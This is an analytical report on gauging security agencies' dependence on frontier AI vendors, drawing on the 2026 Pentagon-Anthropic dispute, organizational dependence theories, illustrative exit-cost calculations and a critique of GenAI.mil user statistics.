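# Indicators that security agencies have become dependent on frontier AI vendors

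## What it means for a security agency to depend on an AI vendor

Security agencies (a state's military, intelligence and internal security bodies) now do part of their work with general-purpose AI models. Only a handful of companies, often called frontier AI vendors, can build the most capable models. In the United States, these are chiefly Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The agencies mostly rent the models instead of building their own, and use them to draft memos, summarize rules, sort intelligence and help choose targets.

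An agency that is only trying out a model can simply stop using it. Once the agency has built its daily work around the model, leaving takes months of disruption, and attaching new conditions to the model's use becomes much harder for everyone involved. Outsiders have trouble distinguishing trial use from dependence because the contracts, the networks and much of the work are secret. The public evidence they must rely on is mostly American, and the fullest record comes from a single episode, the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude in 2026.

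### Who supplies what

One company trains the model, and a cloud provider runs it on government-approved servers. An integrator then combines it with the agency's data and user interfaces in a larger system that the agency's staff use. In November 2024, according to the news report *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, Claude was offered to US intelligence and defense agencies through this kind of arrangement, with Amazon Web Services as the host and the data analytics firm Palantir as the integrator. One firm can also fill two of these roles. For example, Google Cloud (2025) announced that it would supply both the model and the cloud for the Pentagon's staff-wide AI platform.

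An AI vendor may have little control over its model once a security agency has deployed it. The undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describe how Claude reaches military systems. Anthropic hands over a finished model, cloud providers and the Pentagon test it, and the Pentagon approves it. After that, Anthropic cannot see what users type, alter the model or shut it down. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model, which goes through testing again. So if an agency falls out with Anthropic, the model does not stop working immediately, but the agency loses the right to use it, the help of the company's engineers and every later version. These facts concern only Anthropic, and another vendor might keep more control.

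Much of the difficulty of switching models lies in the integrator's part of the system. Palantir connects language models to its military software through a layer it calls the Artificial Intelligence Platform. Commercial customers can pick a model from a catalog, but classified networks severely limit the choice, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Palantir has described its software as model-agnostic. In March 2026, however, Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters that Palantir's main military product contained prompts and workflows that engineers had built with Claude, and that the company would have to rebuild parts of the software to replace Claude. These accounts can both be true, because a system may accept any model and still need a good deal of rework before a new one can do the old one's job. Switching time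 is the time it takes to replace one vendor's model with another's in working systems.

GenAI.mil is one of two American systems that come up constantly in the public evidence. The Pentagon opened the platform in December 2025 to give its staff commercial AI models on unclassified networks. Hegseth's launch memo mentioned tasks such as writing documents and doing research, according to the summary in *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini was the only model there until August 31, 2026, when OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined it.

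The other is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for military intelligence analysis and targeting. It combines sensor feeds on one map, marks possible targets and lets users compare ways of striking them. Every regional US command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Claude powered Maven's language features until the Pentagon removed the model.

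### The dispute of February 2026

In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began to discuss adding Claude to GenAI.mil. Anthropic's usage policy barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, but the Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions and kept those two. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company on February 24, 2026, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop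 using Claude, giving the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to do so, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic on classified networks, according to O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. US strikes on Iran began that weekend, and Claude was in use, according to sources cited in CBS News' *Pentagon formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk*. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. The California court ruled on August 27 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's request for a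 rehearing by the full court was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that it would likely succeed. The Pentagon had stopped using Claude by October 5, over a month past its target, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean summary of a BBC report.

### Adoption and dependence

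An agency depends on a supplier when losing that supplier would seriously harm the agency's work and no substitute is ready. Dependence is narrower than adoption, which covers any use of a tool, including one the agency could easily do without.

An agency can depend more on a model with a few hundred users than on one with a million. Suppose a million staff use an assistant to draft letters. If it becomes unavailable, they use a word processor instead, and the letters go out later and perhaps a little worse. Now suppose a few hundred analysts use a model to pick out the reports that matter from far more than they could ever read, and nobody has kept up the old way of sorting them. If that model becomes unavailable, the analysts' work stops.

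GenAI.mil looks more like the first case, at least so far. The uses listed in OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) are mostly paperwork, such as summarizing policy, drafting contracting documents and making checklists. The platform's user counts are therefore evidence of adoption, but only rough evidence. Within a few days in September 2026, Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (2026) reported that 1.7 million people had ever used the platform, while Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported over 2 million in a single week. Some of that use is also compulsory. In Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), one official said that staff may not bring in a piece of work until they have run it through AI at least once.

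A substitute need not be another AI model. It can be the old manual method, as long as the agency still has the people for it. That condition can lapse quietly. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people, using Maven, matched one from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000. An army that has settled on 20 people cannot go back to 2,000 in a week. (The exercises predate Claude's arrival on classified networks, so they bear on dependence on Maven as a whole and say little about the language model inside it.)

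The order of February 27, which all federal agencies received on the same day, produced something close to this contrast in practice. The government's personnel office blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week, according to emails and notices cited by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The health department, which was also disabling Claude, told staff on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives." The Pentagon's chief information officer gave military units 180 days to comply, and the work took longer than that.

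The civilian agencies had probably only adopted the vendor's AI, while the military had come to depend on it. The civilian agencies' speed is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because officials who obey a president overnight may be accepting a large loss. The six-month period is also weak evidence, since it was granted without anyone measuring whether it suited the task. The Pentagon's overrun is more informative.

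Hegseth's two threats are another hint of dependence. The court observed that they are inconsistent, since one treats Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. The threat to compel supply suggests that officials expected to struggle without the model, although it may also have been a bargaining move.

### One vendor, or all of them

An agency can depend on one company's model (single-vendor dependence) or on frontier AI vendors as a group (class-wide dependence). Class-wide dependence can exist even where the agency could replace any one vendor.

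The Pentagon has admitted to depending on a single vendor. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September 2026 that being "solely reliant on one model" had been a mistake, as Vincent reported. He said that about 90% of the classified work had by then moved off Claude, and that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Michael had led the talks with Anthropic and had a strong reason to call the move a success. Even on his account, the military replaced one frontier model with others from the same small group of companies. Nothing in the public record shows it trying to run Maven without any such model, so the removal is good evidence about dependence on a single vendor but almost no evidence about dependence on frontier vendors as a group. The arms maker Lockheed Martin said in March that it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor" (LLMs are large language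 models, the technology behind Claude and ChatGPT), but that could be true even of a company that could not work for a day without language models.

Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, argue that the class-wide problem is the serious one. They describe AI as the latest stage of a decades-long shift in which the government outsourced military technology and lost the capacity to build or oversee it. Their chief example is Maven, which taxpayers paid to develop but Palantir owns and licenses back to the military. Their opinion essay gives a history of outsourcing and doesn't measure what would happen if the vendors went away. Still, Palantir's ownership of Maven shows that an agency can change the model inside a system and remain just as tied to the integrator.

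When an agency depends on one vendor, that vendor can insist on conditions. When it depends on frontier vendors as a class, it can replace any single vendor that insists, as Hegseth told Anthropic in February when he said the Pentagon had many others to choose from. But dependence on the class makes it harder to impose a rule on all vendors at once. For example, a law that required an outside audit before any further use would affect every system that contains a frontier model. Adding suppliers ends the agency's dependence on a single vendor but not its dependence on the class, which may even grow if a wider choice of models leads the agency to use AI in more of its work. Harper reported that the Pentagon already plans to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks.

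### Terms, and why timing matters

Terms are binding conditions on use, such as prohibited uses, audits, logging, reporting duties and exit rights. Four kinds of actor can set them, and delay harms each in a different way.

Agency leaders can add or remove contract terms. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Leaders have the most choice before engineers build systems around one model, and by early 2026 the Pentagon's classified work was past that point. Michael said, in remarks that CSIS quotes, that the Pentagon was "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not simply switch on others, because fitting each model into protected systems takes a lot of work.

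Vendors set terms through usage policies and by deciding whether to sell. The California court found that Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual, and that the company had no technical way to enforce them and no direct view of what the military did with Claude. A vendor's main source of bargaining power is therefore refusing to supply its models, which is easiest before the first deployment. An agency's dependence should increase that power, since the agency has more to lose, but in practice it also makes refusal harder. The day after the formal notice of the designation arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying models at nominal cost for as long as the transition took, so that troops would not lose important tools in the middle of combat.

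Legislatures can write AI terms into statute or make funding conditional on them, but they act slowly, and programs become established in the meantime. In March 2026 the Pentagon's deputy secretary directed that Maven become a program of record, a status that gives a program its own continuing place in the defense budget. Legislators who threaten to hold up such a program over its AI terms are threatening something commanders already rely on.

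Courts act last, because they must wait for somebody to sue. On April 8 the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation while it heard Anthropic's case. The judges weighed the company's financial losses against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict," as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Here the judges' wartime caution helped an agency get rid of a vendor, but the same caution would presumably make judges reluctant to restrict a model that troops were using.

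The window is the period in which someone can still set terms without more expense or disruption than the parties will accept. It can close at different times for different parties, and it can reopen when a renewal, a new deployment or a change of supplier brings the terms back into negotiation. For example, the plan to bring Claude to GenAI.mil led the Pentagon to demand new terms in 2025. Change is still possible after the window closes. The Pentagon got the terms it wanted on its classified networks from other vendors, but this required more than half a year of migration, which began just as a war did.

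### Where the public evidence comes from

Nobody publishes a measure of how much a security agency depends on an AI vendor, so outsiders have to infer it from documents written for other purposes. In May 2023, for example, the Pentagon published a redacted notice to justify a $13 million purchase of Maven software without competition. The notice named Palantir as the only suitable supplier (Poulson, 2023, *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool*). It can also be read as an official statement that the agency had no substitute for Palantir as its integrator.

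| Kind of evidence | Who produces it |
| --- | --- |
| User counts | Agency officials, in speeches and press releases; vendors and integrators |
| Accounts of use in targeting and intelligence analysis | Reporters, think tanks, integrators' demonstrations |
| Approvals to run on government networks | The agencies that grant them; vendors, who advertise them |
| Contract awards and notices | Agency contracting offices |
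| Budget documents | Defense ministries, in their requests; legislatures, in their bills |
| Records of a vendor's removal or withdrawal | Courts, agency memos, reporters |
| Terms of use | Vendors' policies, agency memos, contracts that come out through lawsuits or leaks |

Most of these producers benefit from seeming advanced, indispensable or in control. Court records are a partial exception, because each side has a motive to contradict the other and a judge notes what neither disputes. The Anthropic litigation gave the public an agreed account of what a model's maker can and cannot do once its model runs on a military network.

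## What theories of dependence say to measure

Social scientists were studying how organizations come to depend on each other decades before language models existed. Their theories help sort the public evidence by identifying the few facts about a relationship that determine who can impose conditions on whom. The four theories most relevant to security agencies come from sociology, the economics of contracts, the economics of switching suppliers and the study of technology policy.

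### Power and dependence

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, treated power as a feature of a relationship. Calling a company powerful means little until one adds over whom, since the same company can dominate one partner and defer to another. His central equation is short:

power of A over B = dependence of B on A

In Emerson's theory, an agency depends more on a vendor when it cares more about the goals the vendor helps it reach, and less when it could more easily reach them without the vendor. That ease depends partly on what it would take to use an alternative, so a rival model that the agency could use only after a year of preparation does little to reduce its dependence today.

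Emerson measured one side's power over another by how much resistance it could overcome. Nobody sees this power until one side demands something the other does not want to give. The Pentagon was using Claude well before the dispute over terms showed how hard the model would be to replace. So a smooth relationship between an agency and its vendor is no evidence that either could end it.

Emerson thought that unequal relationships tend to change because the stronger side uses its advantage and the weaker side looks for a way out. The weaker side can care less about the goal, find another source for it, give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship, or take away the stronger side's alternatives. It usually does the last by joining with others in the same position, as workers do in a union. The Pentagon found another source when it brought in OpenAI's models. AI vendors could in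 principle act like a union by all refusing to sell without, for example, an audit clause, but OpenAI did the opposite when it stepped in for Anthropic.

The weaker side may also adjust its values until giving in no longer hurts. Emerson distinguished this response from the others because it ends the conflict without changing the balance of power, so the weaker side remains just as vulnerable to the next demand.

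Pfeffer and Salancik (1978), in *The External Control of Organizations*, applied Emerson's idea to companies and public bodies, an approach now known as resource dependence. They considered a resource critical to the extent that an organization could not keep functioning without it. Such a resource can make up a very small part of an organization's costs, as Nienhüser (2008) explains in *Resource Dependence Theory*. A model that takes a small share of a defense budget could still be critical, so contract size is a poor guide to dependence. Pfeffer and Salancik also warned that when an organization meets one demand, it invites more, because others conclude that pressure works.

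AcaWiki's summary of *The external control of organizations* lists two further conditions for dependence: how few suppliers control the resource, and who has discretion over its allocation. The Pentagon and Anthropic split that discretion for Claude on military networks, since only Anthropic could supply new versions.

### From open competition to a two-party bargain

An agency that picks a vendor from several bidders may find at renewal that only one of them is a realistic choice. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) attributed this to specific assets, which lose value if their owner uses them for something else or with another partner. Once a deal depends on such assets, competition among many bidders gives way to bargaining between two parties, both during the contract and at renewal. Williamson (1985) had earlier named this change the fundamental transformation.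 The number of bidders for the first contract is therefore a poor measure of how much choice the agency has later.

Some assets are specific to one model from the start, while others become so as people learn on the job. In an agency, such assets might include prompts tuned to one model, test results for that model, and staff's sense of when it is likely to be wrong. Other spending, such as cleaning up data or writing down exactly what an analyst's task involves, is just as useful with the next vendor's model. An observer should therefore try to find out how much of an agency's AI spending would be wasted if the model changed, which is much more informative than the total.

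Williamson also noted that buyers can design out specificity at some sacrifice in performance. An agency could write plain prompts that work passably with every model and forgo the gains from tuning them carefully to one. An integrator's promise of both top performance and easy replacement therefore warrants some doubt.

Specific assets do the most harm when something happens that the contract did not cover. Williamson argues that all complex contracts have gaps, and that the gaps matter when the stakes are high and neither side can easily leave. The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" looks like an example, because it reopened a question that Anthropic's usage policy had settled. Williamson's remedy for the most severe cases is to put buyer and supplier under one owner, which here would mean a government building frontier models itself or taking over a company that does. Few governments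 could build their own. Williamson's theory had been tested more than 800 times by 2006, with broadly favorable results, but it is mainly about when a firm should make something itself and when it should buy, so applying it to armies and AI models is an extrapolation.

The costs of changing supplier also affect prices. Farrell and Klemperer's survey *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) describes how these costs tie customers to early choices and give vendors market power later. Vendors therefore compete hard at the beginning, with introductory offers and price wars. A very low first price is a hint that the vendor expects the customer to stay, though the vendor may also want the prestige of a government client.

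Lock-in of this kind does not always leave the buyer worse off. Farrell and Klemperer point out that early competition for the customer can adequately replace ordinary competition, since the buyer gets its discount in advance. The argument works less well for terms of use, because the agency gets the discount while many of the people the terms would protect, such as citizens whose messages a model might scan, get none of it.

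Network effects are a second source of dependence. They occur when a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it, and they give a vendor power even over buyers whose own switching costs are low. If several military commands share workflows built for one model, a command that leaves loses those workflows even if its own software is easy to change.

### Deciding before the harms are known

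Everything so far assumes that the parties know what conditions they want, but with a new technology they may not. David Collingridge's 1980 work, quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describes this as a dilemma, which is now named after him. While a technology is young, people can still change its course but know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow."

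Collingridge judged decisions partly by their control cost, which is the cost of fixing a decision that turns out to be wrong, and by how long the fix takes. He expected trouble from projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialized infrastructure, such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle. A rented AI model seems more flexible because the agency does not pay to train it, but the classified networks and integrators' software around the model look more like the infrastructure he described.

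He also described what he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners build extra supply in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and the resulting growth seems to prove the planners right. A security agency could do the same by buying AI capacity for the use it expects and then pressing staff to use it. Rising use would then partly reflect the purchase and would be weaker evidence of need.

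His main advice was to keep options open, for example by preferring choices with low fixed costs. In AI contracts, this favors terms for logging, audits and exit rights. An agency or legislature can settle these early because they are useful whatever goes wrong, while a good ban is hard to write before anyone has seen the harm.

### What it costs an agency to leave

An observer can put most of these ideas into one sum:

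cost of exit = rebuilding cost + (monthly loss × switching time)

The rebuilding cost covers new software, prompts, tests and training. The monthly loss is the value of the work the agency cannot do, or does worse, without a working model. The following numbers are invented. An agency would pay $30 million to rebuild, lose $20 million worth of work a month, and need nine months to switch. Leaving would cost it $30 million + ($20 million × 9) = $210 million. The other rows in the table change one or two conditions at a time.

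| Invented case (millions of dollars) | Rebuilding cost | Monthly loss | Months of loss | Cost of exit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No substitute | 30 | 20 | 9 | 210 |
| Staff can still do much of the work by hand | 30 | 5 | 9 | 75 |
| A second model is approved and tested for the task | 10 | 20 | 1 | 30 |
| No substitute, but the old model keeps running for six months | 30 | 20 | 3 | 90 |

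A ready substitute cuts the cost of leaving by $180 million, mostly because it shortens the gap. If keeping the second model tested and up to date costs $12 million a year, the expense is justified when the chance of having to leave is more than about one in fifteen in any year (12 ÷ 180). An agency that thinks a break with its vendor is very unlikely may reasonably skip the expense, but it will be poorly prepared if a break happens.

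The last row is close to what President Trump's order gave the Pentagon. A notice period lets the agency rebuild while still using its deployed copy. With nine months' notice, it would avoid the loss and pay only the $30 million for rebuilding.

The exit cost is also a rough measure of the vendor's power over the agency, in Emerson's sense. If the vendor can credibly threaten to leave, the agency in the first row should accept any demand that costs it less than $210 million. If the agency has a second model ready, it should refuse any demand that costs it more than $30 million.

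The sum is crude because it assumes the new model is exactly as good as the old one and puts a dollar value on missed intelligence, which nobody can do well. It also assumes a constant monthly loss, although a war could multiply it overnight. If the loss in the first row tripled to $60 million, the cost of exit would rise to $570 million without any change to the contract or the software.

### The vendor's side

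Emerson's equation also applies to the vendor's dependence on the agency. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vendor which loses the agency writes off $5 million of specialized work and forgoes $4 million of profit a month for the ten months it takes to find equally good business. Its cost of exit is 5 + (4 × 10) = $45 million. The agency's is $210 million, so the vendor has what Emerson called a power advantage, in this case $165 million.

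A state can change this result because it has powers that other customers lack. It can ban the vendor from other government work, scare off the vendor's private customers with an official label, or try to compel supply. Emerson thought his idea of dependence covered most forms of power, and it does cover coercion, since a vendor depends on the state for permission to trade with everybody else. If an official blacklisting cost the vendor a further $50 million a month for ten months, its total loss would be $545 million, far above the agency's.

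Even if the vendor expects a court to strike the blacklisting down, the threat outweighs the agency's own exit cost as long as the vendor sees more than about a one-in-three chance of the blacklisting taking full effect (165 ÷ 500). Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms despite such a threat, so companies evidently weigh things that this calculation leaves out, such as principle, reputation and staff loyalty.

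Coercion changes which side is likely to give way, but it does not make leaving cheaper for the agency. If the vendor refuses anyway, the agency still has to pay the $210 million.

Some evidence suggests that firms comply more with a state they depend on. Nienhüser cites a study by Pfeffer of Israeli managers, who were more willing to meet government demands the more their companies sold to the state. A later study by Salancik found that US firms more reliant on government work did more to meet the government's demands on equal rights for women. But the Israeli managers were responding to hypothetical demands, and a company may act differently when a real one threatens its business.

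The combined dependence of an agency and its vendor matters, as well as how unequal that dependence is. Gulati and Sytch (2007) distinguished the two in a study of manufacturers and their suppliers. When both sides depended heavily on each other, purchasing worked better for the manufacturer, partly because the two acted jointly and exchanged better information. When the supplier depended more on the manufacturer than the manufacturer did on it, the manufacturer's performance fell. If the same holds for security agencies, an agency with power over its vendor may get a worse product than one in a mutually dependent partnership. But a close partnership is also harder for outsiders to influence.

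### When a legislature wants a term that neither side wants

If a legislature wants outside audits of an AI system and both the agency and the vendor object, the agency and vendor form a coalition of the kind Emerson described. Pfeffer and Salancik went beyond two-party relationships. In their account, an organization faces demands from several outsiders at once, and satisfying one limits what it can do for the rest. Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013), in *More than a Metaphor*, consider this Pfeffer and Salancik's most distinctive and most neglected idea. An agency, for example, needs a model from its vendor and money from the legislature. On Wry and colleagues' reading, the way to find out which matters more is to take one issue at a time and list who cares about it, what each party can withhold and how the parties are connected.

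Suppose, using invented figures, that the audit would cost the agency $5 million and the vendor $10 million, and that the legislature values it at $100 million. Each side would lose far more by parting than by accepting the audit, so both would accept it if they believed that the legislature would otherwise ban the model. They have little reason to believe this, because a ban would cost the agency $210 million, and a legislature that counts the agency's losses as the country's would not accept that loss for an audit worth $100 million. A year or two earlier, when the agency was only trying the model out, the audit would have cost no less, but a ban might have cost only $4 million, so the threat would have been believable.

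If a substitute is ready and its vendor accepts audits, the cost of a ban falls to $30 million and the threat becomes credible again. If every frontier vendor refuses audits, the agency has to work without a frontier model, which might mean spending two years rebuilding older methods. At $100 million for that work and $20 million a month in losses, this class-wide dependence raises the cost of a ban to $580 million.

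Legislatures can also reduce the cost of a ban to the $30 million for rebuilding by having the law take effect in nine months, which gives the agency time to prepare. But the agency may do nothing and bet on an extension, leaving the legislature facing the full $210 million cost when the deadline arrives. Requiring the agency to show progress before then would help.

Williamson proposed presuming that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative that would be better even after counting the cost of switching. By that standard, the legislature should usually leave an entrenched system alone, unless the obstacles to changing it arose unfairly. Collingridge would instead advise the legislature to act before the cost of change builds up, and to keep watching technologies that are already entrenched. The two positions are compatible, but Williamson's test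 gives an agency and a vendor an incentive to entrench a system quickly, because whatever they build then counts against reform.

### Five things to measure

None of these theories gives a level of dependence at which the window closes. Emerson specified only whether each of his two variables raises or lowers dependence, and left how they combine to empirical research. Nienhüser judges resource dependence theory well confirmed overall, but notes that it does not systematically specify when organizations comply with pressure and when they resist. Pfeffer himself complained in 2003 that the theory had become little more than a metaphor. Wry and colleagues checked the articles in 29 journals that cited the book and found that most did so only as a gesture, although the specific hypotheses that researchers had tested mostly held up. Collingridge, according to Genus and Stirling, did not explain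 how people outside a decision could gain influence over it.

The audit example suggests why there may be no general threshold. The window for a term closes when the cost of exit exceeds what the term is worth to whoever wants it, so it can close for an audit while staying open for a rule that the legislature values more. Outsiders cannot observe how much a term is worth to those who want it, but they have a better chance of seeing whether the cost of exit is rising. Five quantities determine most of that cost.

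1. How critical the task is. This sets the monthly loss. The question to ask is what the agency would have to stop doing tomorrow if the model disappeared, and whether people could still do it by hand.

2. Whether a substitute is approved. A model that lacks permission to run on the relevant network cannot help in a hurry. Approval alone is not enough, because an approved model may never have been tested on the task.

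3. Switching time. It multiplies the monthly loss, so small errors in it matter a great deal. The best evidence comes from vendors' actual departures, and otherwise an observer has to rely on officials' estimates and transition plans.

4. How much the agency and its integrator have built around the model. This sets the rebuilding cost and lengthens the switching time. Only work that would lose its value under another model counts.

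5. Who holds the right to end the arrangement, and with how much notice. The agency may have no direct contract with the vendor if it gets the model through an integrator, so the relevant clause may sit in an agreement between two companies. A right to leave at any moment protects the side that holds it, but it exposes the other side to the full cost of an unprepared exit.

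## User counts on official platforms

The number of GenAI.mil users is probably the most quoted statistic about AI in the US military. Most of the published figures count everyone who has ever tried the platform, but officials and reporters have several times presented them as counts of regular use. Readers may therefore conclude that more than a million staff use the platform regularly and that it would be hard to take away.

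### The published figures

The Pentagon does not seem to publish a regular usage report, so a series of user counts has to come from scattered statements. *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), gave a figure in February 2026. Stanley (2026), the head of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), gave Congress another in May in *Written Statement for the Record*. CDAO (2026) gave a third in June.

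Officials gave most of the other user counts at conferences and in interviews, and reporters quoted them directly only some of the time. The trade outlet DefenseScoop published several, in *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* and *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives another. The head of Google's public-sector business supplied one for Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026), and Joshua Marcuse, a Google employee, used another in *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), an essay for the think tank CNAS. Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents* and CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military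 Operations* (2026) also give the number of prompts, the messages users type to the model.

| Date | Figure as worded | Who gave it | Source | Kind of count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | "just 80,000 AI users" | Emil Michael, looking back in June | DefenseScoop | Unclear |
| January 2026 | "1 million users within a month" | Google | Nextgov | Cumulative |
| February 2 | "1.1 million unique users" | Pentagon official | DefenseScoop | Cumulative |
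| February | "surpassed one million unique users" | Press release | War Department | Cumulative |
| March 10 | "has been used by 1.2 million" | Not stated | Engadget | Cumulative |
| April 23 | "more than 1.2 million discrete users" | Jacob Glassman | DefenseScoop | Cumulative |
| April 23 | "actively being used by more than 1.3 million" | Gavin Kliger | Nextgov | Worded as current use |
| May 14 | "over 1.2 million users" | Cameron Stanley | Stanley | Probably cumulative |
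| May 22 | "1.3 million users" | Michael's office, on LinkedIn | CDO Magazine | Probably cumulative |
| June 12 | "one-and-a-half-million people … using AI every day" | Emil Michael | DefenseScoop | Worded as daily |
| June 23 | "Over 1.6 million Department personnel have used" | Official notice | CDAO | Cumulative |
| July 2 | "almost 1.7M users" | Pentagon's chief AI officer | Kelley | Probably cumulative |
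| August 13 | "1.7 million active users" | Joshua Marcuse of Google | CNAS | Worded as current use |
| September 22 | "1.7 million of our 3 million" have used it | James Mazol | Harper | Cumulative |
| September 22 | "about half a million power users" | James Mazol | Harper | Roughly daily |
| September 24 | "more than 2 million users in one week" | Pentagon's chief AI officer | Graham | Weekly |

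### How cumulative counts became daily ones

A cumulative user count can only go up, so someone who opened GenAI.mil once in December, out of curiosity or because they were told to in a message, is still counted the following September.

Official counts of "active" users appear to be cumulative totals. On April 23, Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, said 1.2 million different people had used the platform, while Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, said more than 1.3 million were actively using it. Active users cannot outnumber the people who have ever used a platform, so Kliger was almost certainly giving a slightly newer or less rounded version of the same total. Marcuse's count of "active users" in August also matches the cumulative figure at the time.

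In June, Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, went further and said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day." That figure is between the 1.3 million users of late May and the 1.6 million people said to "have used" the platform by June 23, so it too looks like the cumulative total rather than a daily count. Three days later, The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) reported "1.5 million daily users." The article also said that ChatGPT and Grok were already on the platform, but they arrived more than two months later.

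In September Mazol, a deputy undersecretary in Michael's office, distinguished total users from daily users. He said that of the 1.7 million people who had used GenAI.mil, about half a million seemed to be using generative AI "pretty much every day." That is a third of the figure Michael gave three months earlier, when the platform had fewer users. It is only an estimate, since Mazol didn't explain how often someone had to log in to count as a power user.

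The weekly figure of more than 2 million conflicts with the cumulative figure of 1.7 million, because a platform cannot have more users in one week than it has had in total. The 1.7 million figure was most likely out of date. Officials had been repeating it since early July, and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August may have brought in several hundred thousand new people. The two officials may also have been counting different things, such as people and accounts. If the weekly figure is right, it is better evidence of habitual use than any of the cumulative ones, since it leaves out everyone who tried the platform and gave up. But it covers a single week within a month of two famous products arriving, when many visitors may just have been curious, so a similar figure from a quieter month would be stronger evidence.

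The share of staff who are users is also uncertain, because sources use different workforce totals. Mazol used 3 million personnel and Michael 3.5 million, while Marcuse's "42 percent of the total defense population" implies just over 4 million. With these totals, 1.7 million users make up 57%, 49% or 42% of the workforce, respectively.

### The starting point

The first figure in the series, 80,000 AI users, is the weakest. Michael dated it to December 2025, when GenAI.mil opened, but Mazol dated it to the start of Trump's second term, about eleven months earlier. The Next Web instead described the 80,000 as users of GenAI.mil itself.

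None of these versions fits well with the history of NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Air Force Research Laboratory opened in June 2024. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*, more than 80,000 members of the Air Force and Space Force had tried it within three months, and 700,000 people across the Pentagon had used it by December 2025. The 80,000 may be an old count from one tool or a count of regular users at some later date.

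The most dramatic growth claims result from the choice of baseline. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use*, repeated a growth rate based on an increase from 80,000 to 1.5 million. Starting from NIPRGPT's 700,000, which is at least the same kind of count as the 1.5 million, the increase is 114%. Even that is probably too high, since the military had other chatbots before GenAI.mil, such as CamoGPT and Ask Sage, and some of their users had never used NIPRGPT.

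### A check against the number of prompts

A daily user has to send at least one prompt a day, so the number of daily users can't exceed the number of prompts per day. The Pentagon has released enough figures to calculate this limit.

CDO Magazine took its figure of more than 57 million prompts from a LinkedIn post by the Office of the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, which Michael runs. The figure fits with the 40 million that Engadget reported in March and with the "tens of millions" in CDAO's June notice. GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 164 days before CDO Magazine's report of May 22:

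57,000,000 ÷ 164 ≈ 350,000 prompts a day

So the platform averaged at most 350,000 daily users over that period. Most staff don't work weekends, so it may be fairer to assume that every prompt was sent on one of the roughly 115 working days, which raises the maximum to just under 500,000. The real average must have been well below both figures, because people who use a chatbot for work usually send more than one message a day. If each user sent five prompts a day (a guess), the platform would have had about 100,000 users on a typical working day.

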